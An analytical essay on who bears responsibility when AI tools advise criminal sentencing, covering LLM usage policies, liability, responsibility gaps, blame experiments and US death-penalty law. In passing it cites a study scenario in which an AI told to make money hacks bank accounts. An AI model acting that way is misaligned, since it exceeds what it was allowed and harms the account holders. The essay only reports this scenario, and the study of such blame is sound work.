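*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. But the EU directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not extra time in prison, so a prisoner would have to prove something like a medically recognised psychological injury. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in discrimination claims.

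### What LLM developers' terms allow

A court that uses a general-purpose LLM also accepts its developer's terms. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibited using the company's models to "make or suggest decisions" in criminal justice, including decisions to sentence someone or grant early release, which ruled out AI advisors as well as AI judges.

An older Anthropic policy listed "eligibility for parole or sentencing decisions" among the prohibited uses. A later version, quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, prohibited making "determinations on criminal justice applications". Under that version, a judge could have argued that she had made the determination herself. The word "suggest" in the newer wording rules out that argument.

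Courts may still use the models for legal research and analysis. A clerk can ask how appeal courts have treated burglars who use heroin, but not how long Reed should serve. A summary of Reed's file with a paragraph on his prospects falls between the two. Anthropic may agree to different limits with a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate.

OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including law and law enforcement. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI also refuses to support high-stakes decisions "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". Under this wording, a judge could ask an AI for a recommended sentence as long as she reviewed it.

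Such terms can shift some responsibility from the company to the court. A judge who asks Claude for a sentence has broken a rule that she or her court accepted, so she can't easily complain that the product was unsuitable. But Reed accepted no terms, and a company that knows people ignore a rule can't rely on the rule alone. Enforcement matters more, because without it the ban is mostly a disclaimer. Anthropic monitors use and can suspend accounts, and a model can refuse to answer, as Claude Sonnet 4 effectively did when a researcher asked it to sentence an embezzler.

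Anthropic would bear more responsibility if it signed a special contract letting a state's courts use Claude to propose sentences. Signing would mean it had judged the safeguards good enough for that purpose, and it should have to answer for that judgment.

For permitted high-risk uses, such as preparing legal documents for somebody to file, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the output and remain responsible for it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with older technological disasters, criticises companies that put a human in the loop and then disclaim responsibility for the harm. Its example is a nurse who takes the blame for not catching a chatbot's dangerous prescription. The criticism is strong where the reviewer can't realistically check the output, but weaker for a lawyer, who can look up a case in a minute.

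### Data entry and the lawyers

The person who records the facts, usually a probation officer, can check a conviction against the court file but often can't tell how much each answer will change the score. If she gets a fact wrong, the defendant can seek a new sentence. In *Townsend v. Burke* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state had violated due process by sentencing a man who had no lawyer on the basis of false assumptions about his criminal record. The defendant probably can't get damages from the officer, because federal appeals courts have often extended judges' immunity to officers who write pre-sentence reports.

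The defence lawyer is best placed to catch such an error, since she can ask her client whether the record is right. If she doesn't, the client can argue that he had ineffective counsel. The Supreme Court's decision in *Glover v. United States* (2001) supports that argument, because it held that any extra time in prison can count as harm from a lawyer's mistake. Prosecutors have absolute immunity from damages for their work in court, but they can face professional discipline, such as Leslie's six-month suspension in Georgia.

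### Gaps, many hands and crumple zones

Every one of these people controls something, yet a harm may still occur for which none of them is to blame. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004, in an essay about machines that learn. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his explanation that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Robert Sparrow made the idea vivid with an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, reduce the argument to three steps:

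1. A self-learning, autonomous system can't be morally responsible for its actions.
2. In some situations, no programmer, user or owner can justly be held responsible for those actions either.
3. So some harms are ones for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

Step 2 relies on the principle that people are to blame only for what they can control. Kneer and Christen give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. If she had the car checked regularly and couldn't have foreseen the failure, she isn't to blame for the crash.

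This argument doesn't fit most sentencing tools well. The maker of COMPAS, for example, can work out in advance what score any set of answers will produce. An LLM fits better, since its developer can't predict what it will write about Reed. But Sparrow's aircraft drops the bomb itself, while an advisor's recommendation has no effect until somebody acts on it.

The problem of many hands is more likely in court. Many people each contribute a little to the result, and each can reasonably say that others were supposed to catch the mistake. Suppose the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the judge each check for false convictions. If each misses half of them, independently of the others, one in eight will get through. If each takes less care because the other two are also checking, and misses 80%, about 51% will get through. Adding another human check can therefore prevent fewer errors than it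 seems to.

Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone" is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap. A human close to the system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. In Elish's example from aviation, if the autopilot worked as certified, people conclude that the pilot must have made the error. A validated risk score could put a judge in the same position. The vendor could point to its validation study and the state to its warnings, so the judge would be blamed for any mistake.

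A judge is an unusual crumple zone because immunity protects her from most legal consequences. If Albright is right about blame, the advice may also protect her reputation when she follows it and put it at risk only when she doesn't. The probation officer who typed in the answers has less power and protection than the judge. Leslie isn't a crumple zone, because she could have checked her citations and chose not to.

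### Replies to the gap

The most direct reply is that a judge who chooses to rely on advice is responsible for relying on it. By this standard, even Taylor's Judge Joe has to answer for always trusting the program. Kneer and Christen describe a similar view from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who compares using AI to supervising people. A supervisor sometimes has to answer for what her staff do, even if she didn't do it herself.

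The reply is right but incomplete, because relying on something can be reasonable. Judges have long trusted probation officers to copy out a criminal record correctly, and a judge who does so with no reason to suspect an error has done nothing wrong if the record turns out to be false. She is responsible for a sensible decision, so either somebody else is responsible for the error or nobody is.

Institutions can deal with the remaining cases by accepting responsibility in advance. Lima and colleagues cite Champagne and Tonkens, who argue that people who supervise or deploy an autonomous system should take responsibility for it. A state could promise by statute to tell people when an error in its AI advisor had lengthened their sentences, return their cases to court and pay them a fixed sum for each extra day, without requiring proof of fault. Employers already take on similar responsibility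 for their employees. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%.

Such a promise provides money and an explanation, but it doesn't give people anyone to blame. John Danaher, another philosopher, thinks this will leave them dissatisfied, because people want to punish somebody for a serious harm. If nobody deserves the punishment, they may punish someone anyway, and the probation officer is at real risk of being that person.

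Courts can perhaps accept some wrongful sentences for which nobody is to blame, because they already do. A careful judge working without software will sometimes overestimate how dangerous a man is and give him too long a sentence, and nobody thinks she should pay damages or resign. This is tolerable because she has to give reasons and an appeal court can correct her. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish the culpability gap, in which nobody is to blame, from accountability gaps, in which nobody can explain the decision. An AI advisor that leaves the judge unable to explain the sentence creates a worse problem than one that only adds to the careful mistakes courts already deal with.

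### Whether a human final decision closes the gap

When rules reserve the sentencing decision to a human, whether that person is responsible depends on what they can control and know. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises two tests for this from the literature on human control. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to human reasons. "Tracing" requires a person or institution that understands the system well enough to answer for it. A judge who signs a recommendation after two minutes meets neither test, and whoever gave her so little time shares the blame for that.

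*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how much choice people need before they feel responsible. In the study, 274 participants oversaw a delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six actions, and software made six, four, two or only one of them available to each participant. Everyone could also reject them all. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while people with two felt about as responsible as people with six.

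This is good news for courts only up to a point. The participants were inexperienced and nobody got hurt. More importantly, feeling responsible isn't the same as having enough control to be responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could offer one sensible option and one absurd one, and the choice would then be a pretence. A judge who can either accept 14 months or write two pages explaining why not has two options. She may go home feeling that she decided. (In American death penalty cases, a sentencer's sense of responsibility has legal weight of its own, under *Caldwell v. Mississippi*.)

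Leaving the final decision to a human can even worsen the defendant's legal position. According to Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), the trial judge in the Rodgers case wrote that the assessment "merely informs a judge's decision". He had also held that Rodgers hadn't plausibly shown that the tool was the legal cause of the death, a question the appeal court left open. If other courts reason this way about sentences, a vendor will escape liability because the judge made the decision, and the judge will be protected by judicial immunity. The defendant could still appeal, but the rule that a human must decide, which was meant to give him someone to hold responsible, would have helped remove the only party he could sue.

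### How people assign blame

The public may see this differently from lawyers and philosophers. Lima and colleagues showed about 400 Americans short stories based on real COMPAS cases from Florida, in which a court granted or denied bail. In one study, participants rated the judge's adviser, either an AI program or another judge. In the other, they rated the decision-maker, either an AI program or a human.

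In both studies, participants blamed the AI and the human to a similar degree and held them similarly liable. But they distinguished between the two on duties, rating humans higher for having the task, authority and skills to protect defendants or prevent crime. Participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify itself, and they agreed almost as strongly for AI as for humans.

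These results can't show whether advice reduces how much people blame the judge. In every story in the adviser study, the judge followed the advice, but participants rated only the adviser.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, address that question more directly. Their 300 participants read about a legal decision that was wrong because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, the AI only searched for and organised documents. In another, it made a recommendation that the human reviewer could examine and reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis while the reviewer looked for obvious procedural errors.

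| Role of the AI | Responsibility put on the human (1 to 7) | Responsibility put on the AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Organises documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Makes a recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Does most of the analysis | 3.87 | 4.76 |

Participants assigned the least responsibility to the reviewer who did least, which is the opposite of a crumple zone. This would give judges a bad incentive if they noticed it. But the study's versions changed the reviewer's authority along with the AI's role, so participants may have excused the reviewer for having little power. Liu and Li also can't say at what stage or why 18 of the original 318 people dropped out of the data.

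Other experiments suggest that people blame software more when it appears to choose the harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI to make money and it hacked bank accounts. Participants gave the AI a blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people also blame an AI more if they think it has a mind, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. When an AI only advises, people can hold it almost as responsible as a human adviser. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), people who had seen someone follow advice to be generous gave a human adviser a responsibility score of 37.5 and an AI adviser 35.

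An AI can't pay damages or go to prison, so it matters who takes the blame instead. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for an accident involving AI among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the AI itself. Of those who passed a comprehension check, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

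Three participants started from the same division of fault: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved all of the AI's share to the company. Another scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion, to about 12%, 47% and 41%. The last gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, more than doubling the victim's share although the accident hadn't changed.

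In 71 of 97 responses that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or the victim instead of the company. Much of this happened because the remaining shares had to add up to 100%. After accounting for proportional scaling, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the user or the victim in 26 of 95 responses.

At a sentencing, the judge is the user and the defendant is the person harmed. Blame could move to the judge, which at least fits her authority. It could also move to the defendant because he committed a crime, and a public with little sympathy for him may not look hard for anyone else to blame. The experiment concerned accidents, so applying it to sentencing is only a guess.

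### An eight-year sentence that should have been five

Marsh, an invented defendant sentenced under American law, robbed a petrol station with a knife. The judge gives him eight years. She later confirms that with the right information she would have given him five, so we can call the sentence wrong without settling what robbers deserve. The mistake could have happened in at least four ways.

| What went wrong | Causes | To blame | Must explain | Likely legal consequences |
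|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Officer, tool, judge | Officer or defence lawyer, if careless | Probation service, judge | New sentence; damages unlikely |
| Defect the vendor knew of | Vendor, tool, judge | Vendor | Vendor, state | New sentence; claim against the vendor uncertain |
| Sound advice misread | Judge | Judge, perhaps the court | Judge | New sentence if the record shows the error |
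| Invented precedent | LLM, clerk, lawyers, judge | Everyone who could have checked | Judge | New sentence; discipline for a lawyer who filed it |

**Wrong data.** A probation officer enters two robberies on Marsh's record that another man with the same name committed. Marsh's score rises from decile 5 to decile 9, and the system recommends eight years. The officer is to blame if she had the dates of birth in front of her, but much less so if the police database had already merged the two men's records. Marsh would have spotted the robberies immediately, so his lawyer is to blame if she had the list of inputs and never showed it to him. The judge heard no objection, so she probably isn't to blame, but she still has to answer for the sentence because she imposed it.

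**A known defect.** In March, the vendor's engineers discover that an update counts some convictions twice. The company schedules a repair for September and tells no court. Marsh's hearing is in June. Like the driver whose wheel came off, the judge is not to blame, provided that the court tested the update before using it. If it didn't, the court shares the blame for a fault it could have found. The vendor knew about the defect and could have prevented the harm by emailing the courts, so it is plainly to blame, even if no law makes it pay Marsh. It also owes the state a list of everyone affected, and the state owes each of them a notice. Otherwise, only defendants whose lawyers happen to find the defect will get a new sentence.

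**The judge misreads a correct score.** The tool correctly puts Marsh in decile 8, but the judge takes this to mean an 80% chance of another robbery and adds three years to protect the public. The mistake is hers alone, and a vendor that explained its deciles properly bears little responsibility. If the court's own form prints a large red "8" with no reoffending rate beside it, however, the people who designed the form share the blame. Marsh's appeal depends on whether the judge wrote down her reasoning. His lawyer can show that the 80% figure is wrong if her reasons mention it, but if they only mention "high risk", the appeal court may never learn how she read the score.

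Suppose a clerk asks an LLM for research, and it cites a nonexistent appeal decision that sets a minimum of eight years for robbing a shop with a knife. The clerk puts the citation in a note, which both lawyers read and the judge follows. The others' failure to catch the mistake excuses none of them, because any of them could have found it with one search. The LLM's developer couldn't have foreseen this particular invention, but it knows that its models invent cases. Nor can it argue that the court broke its terms of use if those terms allow legal research, as Anthropic's do. A company that sells a legal research product without a citation check has less excuse than one that offers a general chatbot and warns users to verify everything.

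In all four versions, a new sentence is Marsh's most realistic remedy, and its value depends on when somebody finds the error. Ignoring early release, if $t$ is the number of years he has served by then, the time he has lost is

$$L(t) = \max(0,\ t - 5), \quad 0 \le t \le 8$$

If Reed's lawyer finds the mistake in the second year, the court can correct the sentence before he serves any extra time. By the time the vendor admits the defect after six and a half years, he would have served eighteen extra months that no appeal court could give back. Shorter sentences leave less time to correct a mistake. If Reed had received 14 months when he should have received 9, an appeal decided after a year would free him three months late.

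## AI advice in death penalty cases

A court that finds a mistake in a prison sentence can release the prisoner early, but it can't undo an execution. American law therefore requires more care in capital sentencing, when a sentencer chooses between death and a lesser punishment. Courts also ask whether the people who chose the sentence understood that the choice was theirs, a question that wouldn't arise in Reed's burglary or Marsh's robbery. An AI advisor could weaken that understanding even if its advice were accurate.

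### Who chooses between life and death

An American death penalty trial has two phases. The jury first decides whether the defendant is guilty, and then the two sides present evidence about the sentence. The defendant becomes eligible for death only if the prosecution proves at least one aggravating factor, such as killing for money. The sentencer weighs the aggravating factors against the mitigating evidence, which consists of facts about the defendant or the crime that support a lesser sentence.

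*More than Just a Factfinder*, a law review note on jury sentencing, explains how two Supreme Court decisions divide capital sentencing between judges and juries. Under *Ring v. Arizona* (2002), a jury must find the facts that make a defendant eligible for death. *Hurst v. Florida* (2016) struck down a system in which the jury only advised and the judge made the necessary findings. But neither decision clearly requires a jury to choose the final sentence. In *Ring*, Justice Scalia wrote that judges could still make that choice, while Justice Breyer would have required juries to make it in every capital case.

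The states have settled the question differently. The note describes the position in about 2021:

| Who could impose a death sentence | Where |
|---|---|
| Only a unanimous jury | 22 jurisdictions |
| Three judges who all agree, after a jury finds an aggravating factor | Nebraska |
| One judge, after a jury finds an aggravating factor | Montana |
| A jury, or the judge if the jury can't agree on the sentence | Indiana, Missouri |
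| A judge, if at least ten of twelve jurors vote for death | Alabama |

Florida then required a unanimous jury, but in 2023 it lowered the requirement to eight of twelve jurors, with the judge making the final choice.

An AI system's advice would therefore go to a trained judge in Nebraska and, in most other places, to twelve jurors who have probably never sentenced anyone. *Ring* and *Hurst* also mean that software can't find an aggravating factor in the jury's place. A state might try to get around this by making a risk score in decile 9 or 10 an aggravating factor. The jury would then only have to find that the score was in that range, which nobody would dispute, and the software would in effect have decided that the defendant was eligible for death. A court would probably reject this, because under the line of cases behind *Ring*, judges consider a finding's effect on the punishment,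 not its label.

China's Supreme People's Court has told judges to use AI output only for reference. Since 2007, the court has had to approve every death sentence before an execution, except those with a two-year reprieve, which provincial high courts approve. In Japan, three professional judges and six citizens decide the sentence together in the most serious cases, by a majority that must include at least one professional judge.

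### The rule in *Caldwell*

The American rule about a sentencer's sense of responsibility comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985). Bobby Caldwell shot and killed someone while robbing a small grocery store. His lawyers told the jury about his youth, family and poverty, asked for mercy, and described the decision as an awesome responsibility. The prosecutor called this unfair and told the jurors that "your decision is not the final decision" because the state's supreme court would automatically review a death sentence. The defence objected, but the judge said the jurors needed this information to avoid confusion. They sentenced Caldwell to death.

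The Supreme Court vacated the sentence, five to three. Justice Marshall wrote that a death sentence can't rest on the decision of a sentencer "who has been led to believe" that responsibility for it lies elsewhere. The Court had allowed juries so much discretion in capital cases only because it assumed jurors would take the decision seriously. That assumption fails if the state tells them the decision isn't really theirs.

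Marshall gave four reasons to fear that such a jury would lean towards death:

1. An appeal court can't do the jury's job. It works from a written record, doesn't see the defendant or the witnesses, and presumes that the sentence was correct. A plea for mercy has no place there.
2. Jurors who aren't convinced that death is right may vote for it anyway to express their disgust, expecting someone else to correct them.
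3. The appeal court reviews only death sentences. Jurors who want to hand over the decision can do so only by choosing death.
4. Jurors find the decision frightening, so they will be glad to hear that it belongs to someone else. Those who favour death can also use the appeal to win over those who hesitate.

The U.S. Supreme Court vacated Caldwell's sentence because it couldn't say that the prosecutor's words had no effect on the sentencing decision. Caldwell didn't have to prove that they had changed the result. Eric Loomis had a much harder task in Wisconsin, where he bore the burden of proof.

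In dissent, Justice Rehnquist pointed out that the prosecutor went on to tell the jurors that deciding the facts was their job alone, and he doubted that a few remarks had made them see their decision as secondary. He also noted that the majority had only assumed that jurors who feel less responsible are more likely to vote for death. The assumption is plausible, but Marshall's opinion supports it with reasoning about how jurors might behave rather than with measurements.

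### Whether an AI recommendation could have the same effect

The Supreme Court developed this rule in cases about prosecutors, judges and other juries, and applying it to an AI advisor is an inference. The inference has three steps:

1. A death sentence is invalid if the state led the sentencer to believe that responsibility for the decision lay elsewhere.
2. The state could present AI advice in a way that creates this belief.
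3. So a death sentence that followed such advice could be invalid.

Step 2 needs the most support. Suppose a defendant named Hale killed a security guard during a robbery when he was 20, and the jury has to choose between death and life without parole. A state AI system has analyzed the case file and recommends death. The prosecutor tells the jurors that the system has already weighed everything about Hale and that they need only confirm the result. A juror who believed this would think the system had made the decision.

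Marshall's first reason applies to Hale at least as strongly as it did to Caldwell. Appeal court judges hear no witnesses, but they have the legal authority to set a sentence aside and can be made to explain their decisions. The software has no such authority, so if the jurors leave the question to it, Hale could die even though no one with the authority to sentence him to death had decided that he should.

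The concern about juries sending a message hardly applies, because it depends on a promise that somebody will correct the jury afterwards, and the system makes its recommendation before the jury votes. Jurors might still expect a correction if they heard that a second program checks every verdict for errors.

The argument about one-sided review depends on how the state uses the system. If the prosecutor can choose whether to show the recommendation, jurors will mostly see recommendations of death, and the relief they feel will be about choosing death. If every jury sees a recommendation and some are for life, the same relief could help a juror who wants to spare the defendant but is afraid of what the victim's family will think.

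Marshall's last reason applies to AI almost unchanged. He thought many jurors would feel that the judges of a state's highest court had more right to decide than they did. A juror who has never studied criminal behaviour could easily feel the same about a system that has processed thousands of murder cases. Chakravarti's worry that AI can feel like relief from the hard part of a decision is most serious in death penalty cases, where the decision is hardest.

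Step 2 seems sound if the prosecutor tells the jury that the system decides the sentence, but this is less clear if the prosecutor only shows the jury the word "death" on a screen without saying whose decision it is.

### How later cases narrowed the rule

Justice O'Connor cast the fifth vote in *Caldwell*, and she joined only part of Marshall's opinion. She objected to the prosecutor's remarks both because they were inaccurate and because they made the jury feel less responsible. An appeal court in Mississippi could overturn a death sentence only in limited circumstances, and the jurors had no way of knowing that. She thought the Constitution allowed states to tell jurors accurately how appeals work.

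Her view became the rule in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dugger v. Adams* (1989). A Florida trial judge had repeatedly told jurors that they were only advising him. He said the decision would be his and "it has to be on my conscience". They recommended death, and he imposed it. The defendant, Aubrey Adams, later argued that the judge had misled the jurors, since Florida judges could reject a jury's recommendation only in very clear cases. The Court ruled against him because his lawyers hadn't objected under state law at the time, and it did not decide whether the judge had misinformed the jury. But it said that a defendant who relies on *Caldwell* must show that the remarks wrongly described the jury's role under local law.

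In *Romano v. Oklahoma* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the *Caldwell* rule to a jury that had been given accurate information. At John Romano's murder trial, the prosecution showed jurors that another jury had already sentenced him to death for a different murder. They might well have thought that he would die whatever they decided, and they also sentenced him to death. An appeal court later overturned the earlier conviction, but a retrial ended in another death sentence. The justices voted five to four to uphold the second jury's sentence, because nobody had "affirmatively misled" the jurors about their role. O'Connor (1994) wrote separately that her vote in *Caldwell* had depended on the prosecutor's argument being inaccurate. She accepted that accurate information might make jurors feel less responsible, but said that this wouldn't make it unconstitutional.

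Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought that *Caldwell* was mainly about whether jurors accept their responsibility, and that a true statement can weaken their sense of responsibility as much as a false one. That seems right as a claim about psychology. She also conceded that knowing about an earlier death sentence could push a jury either way, since some jurors might vote for life because they expect the earlier sentence to be carried out.

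The rule is also weaker than the ordinary guarantee of a fair hearing. In *Sawyer v. Smith*, the U.S. Supreme Court described it as an additional protection for accuracy in capital cases, not an absolute requirement of fundamental fairness.

These limits matter more than the rule for an AI advisor. The last column of this table is an inference from the cases, since none of them involved software.

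| What happens at Hale's sentencing | Is it misleading about the sentencer's role? | Claim under *Caldwell* |
|---|---|---|
| The prosecutor says that the system decides and the jury confirms | Yes | Strong, if the judge doesn't correct it |
| The judge says that jurors may reject the advice only if they find an error in it, which isn't the law | Yes | Strong |
| The judge says that the system recommends death and the jury is free to disagree | No | Weak, even if jurors feel relieved |
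| The prosecutor says that the system is right 95% of the time, which is false | No, it is misleading about the software | Weak, though Hale could argue that the hearing was unfair |
| A judge sitting without a jury reads the recommendation | No | Weak |

The last row reflects a general presumption that trial judges know the law. A judge who imposes a sentence presumably knows that she is responsible for it, so a court is unlikely to accept that an AI recommendation led her to believe otherwise. But the *Caldwell* opinion uses the word "sentencer" and not only "jury". If a state instructed judges in its manual to treat the recommendation as binding when it wasn't, a defendant would at least have an argument.

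*Caldwell* therefore protects Hale if jurors are misled about who decides his sentence, but probably not if accurate advice makes them feel less responsible for sentencing him to death. The second problem is more likely once prosecutors have learned to avoid misleading jurors about who decides.

### Advisory juries

American courts already have long experience with advice in capital cases, because several states used to have the jury recommend a sentence and the judge impose it. Louise Harris, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Harris v. Alabama*, had arranged her husband's murder, partly for about $250,000 in death benefits. She had no criminal record, was raising seven children and held three jobs. The jury voted seven to five to recommend life without parole, but the judge sentenced her to death.

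Alabama law told judges to "consider" the jury's recommendation without saying how much weight to give it. Harris argued that this allowed arbitrary sentences, and she had some evidence. One Alabama judge had given a jury's advice great weight, while another had dismissed a verdict as bizarre. The Court held in 1995 that the Constitution doesn't require a state to fix the weight, and it saw no reason to expect judges to treat advice uniformly.

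*Harris* relied on an earlier decision that *Hurst* later overruled in part, and Alabama stopped letting judges override juries in 2017. But what the U.S. Supreme Court said about the effect of bad advice may still be useful to a defendant. If a jury based its recommendation on an invalid aggravating factor and the judge considered that recommendation, the sentence was also flawed, whether the judge gave the advice great weight or only some.

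If courts applied this to software, it would help defendants more than *Caldwell* does. Suppose the system recommended death for Hale partly because it had counted another man's robbery as his. The judge might say that she gave the recommendation little weight, which is roughly what saved the sentence in *Loomis*. But under the reasoning in *Harris*, it would be enough that she had considered it. A state could reply that the statute gives a formal role to a jury's recommendation and not to the software's, but that reply would fail if the statute mentioned the software's recommendation too.

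Justice Stevens's dissent in *Harris* reports how judges in three states had used their power to reject a jury's advice:

| State | Jury recommended life, judge imposed death | Jury recommended death, judge imposed life |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 47 | 5 |
| Florida (1972 to early 1992) | 134 | about 51 |
| Indiana (1980 to early 1994) | 8 | 4 |

Stevens attributed this to political pressure on judges. The figures don't give override rates, because he doesn't say how many recommendations for life and for death the judges received. The majority added that nobody knew how often judges who imposed life on a jury's advice would otherwise have imposed death. Still, the figures give reason not to assume that a human with the power to reject advice will use that power for mercy.

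More recent figures also show judges choosing death more often than juries. *Who Should Make a Decision on Life and Death?*, by POGO, an advocacy group that organised a brief against judge-imposed death sentences, covers Missouri cases since 2000. Juries that reached a decision chose death in 64% of cases, and judges who took over from deadlocked juries chose it in 86%. The judges and juries decided different cases, so the gap may not be entirely due to the judges. In Delaware, juries sentenced 11 of 57 defendants (19%) to death, while judges sentenced 31 of 58 (53%). The researchers who compared the Delaware cases thought differences between the cases were unlikely to explain the gap.

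### How jurors talked about a "recommendation"

The experience of advisory jurors bears more directly on responsibility. In *Where's the Buck?*, Hoffmann (1995) published interviews with former capital jurors in Indiana, where the judge then made the final sentencing decision. The interviews were part of the Capital Jury Project, a national study of how capital juries decide.

Almost all the jurors said it had been hard to accept responsibility for the defendant's fate. Many vividly remembered the judge calling their verdict a recommendation. One said this was all they ever heard, and that the court wanted to make sure they didn't think they were actually killing the man. Another, whose jury had recommended death, told the interviewer she had no thoughts about whether the defendant should die, because the choice belonged to the judge.

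Most juries included a few "responsibility holdouts", Hoffmann's term for jurors who wanted more time than the rest. The other jurors often won them over by reminding them that the verdict was only a recommendation. One woman who opposed the death penalty gave way partly because the judge could overturn the result. "It seemed to clear her conscience," another juror said. Another holdout voted for death even though she knew that most judges follow the jury. She said that calling the verdict a recommendation had relieved some of her guilt.

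This is close to what Marshall predicted in his fourth reason, except that Indiana's judges were describing the law correctly. The jury's verdict was a recommendation, so under *Romano* these defendants would probably have had no claim.

Feeling less responsible didn't always lead jurors to recommend a death sentence. On one jury, everybody wanted a life sentence, but the jurors disagreed about whether the killing had been intentional. They feared the judge might choose death if they reported no agreement, so they compromised on the facts to recommend life. On another jury, a woman refused to convict if it meant sharing responsibility for an execution. The others agreed to recommend life and got their guilty verdict. At least one of them says they hoped the judge would impose death anyway, and he did.

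The interviews show how jurors used the word "recommendation," but Hoffmann gives no counts and says the interviews can't show how often the word changed a sentence. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the Indiana jurors advised someone who would decide after them, while Hale's jurors would receive advice and then decide. Hale's jurors couldn't truthfully tell a holdout that the system would make the final decision.

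Jurors in the majority could tell a holdout that the AI system had recommended the same sentence they favoured. One Indiana juror had wanted death but gave in to a majority for life, partly because he couldn't see how everyone else could be wrong. An AI recommendation that matched the majority's view would add to this pressure as another juror would, but the holdout couldn't question the system about its reasons in the jury room. A recommendation for life, though, might give a lone juror who favoured life the confidence to hold out.

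At present the state must not mislead jurors about their role. Hoffmann would change this duty by requiring judges to tell every capital jury, firmly and plainly, that each juror is personally and morally responsible for the sentence. This instruction would be easy to give and would suit a trial with AI advice well. However, his interviews suggest that jurors want to play down their responsibility and will use almost any information to do so, which could weaken the instruction's effect.

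### The defendant as an individual

A death sentence must also rest on a judgment about the particular defendant. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made death automatic for certain murders. *Preserving Precedent on Capital Mitigation*, an essay by a law professor at DePaul University, recounts the lead opinion's objection that such a law treats people as members of a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". The statute in *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978) had kept the sentencer from weighing the defendant's minor part in the crime and her lack of intent to kill. The Court held that a sentencer must be free to consider any aspect of the defendant's character or record, and any circumstance of the offence, that the defence offers as a reason for a lesser sentence.

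A risk score doesn't by itself breach *Woodson*, even though it describes a group of people who resemble the defendant on a few measures, because it doesn't make death automatic. *Lockett* forbids states to exclude mitigating evidence, so it doesn't prevent them from admitting a score. Using an AI advisor would break these rules if its recommendation bound the sentencer, or if the state stopped the defence from presenting a mitigating fact that the system had no field for.

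LLM summaries could do similar damage without breaking any rule. Suppose Hale's school records run to 900 pages, and a teacher's note on page 612 describes bruises on his arms. The law allows the judge to consider the note, but she can't do so if she reads only a four-page summary that leaves it out, even though no official has excluded any evidence.

The same fact can also count for or against a defendant. Caldwell's lawyers offered his youth as a reason for mercy, but youth raises a COMPAS score for violence. Childhood abuse and addiction can likewise count either way. Combining these facts into a single recommendation requires deciding which way each one counts, a decision the law leaves to the sentencer. Each juror may decide separately which facts are mitigating.

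These protections may not last. *Preserving Precedent on Capital Mitigation* describes a footnote in *United States v. Tsarnaev* (2022), the Boston Marathon bombing case, in which Justice Thomas noted the argument that the Eighth Amendment governs the kind of punishment and not the process of imposing it. Justice Scalia had argued earlier that letting jurors show mercy for any reason brought back the arbitrariness that the Court had tried to remove. An AI advisor that gave the same advice in the same circumstances would appeal to someone who held Scalia's view, while someone who accepts *Lockett* would tolerate the variation that comes from letting jurors respond to the defendant as a person.

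### Forecasts of future dangerousness

Some states make a forecast of the defendant's future conduct part of the death penalty decision. A Texas jury can impose death only if it finds that the defendant would probably commit violent crimes that threaten society. In Oklahoma, being a continuing threat to society is an aggravating factor, and the prosecution relied on it against Romano. AI advice could most easily enter a capital trial through these forecasts, because risk tools are designed to make them.

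The Supreme Court allowed expert predictions of future violence in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). Two psychiatrists who had never examined Thomas Barefoot told a Texas jury that he would be violent in the future, and one said he was 100 percent certain. The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that such long-term predictions were wrong about two times in three. The majority still admitted the testimony, reasoning that cross-examination and opposing experts would expose its weaknesses. That reasoning gives a defendant a good argument against secret software, because a lawyer can ask a psychiatrist how he reached his opinion but can't examine how the software weighs each factor if the weights are hidden.

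In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a psychologist called by the defence thought that Duane Buck was unlikely to be violent in prison, but he also listed the fact that Buck is black as a factor that made violence more likely. The state argued that this had been a small part of the hearing. Chief Justice Roberts answered that "some toxins can be deadly in small doses", and the Court ruled for Buck because his own lawyer had put the evidence before the jury. A modern risk tool wouldn't list race, but it could still use arrest records shaped by policing, and a jury would find their influence harder to spot than the word "black" in a report.

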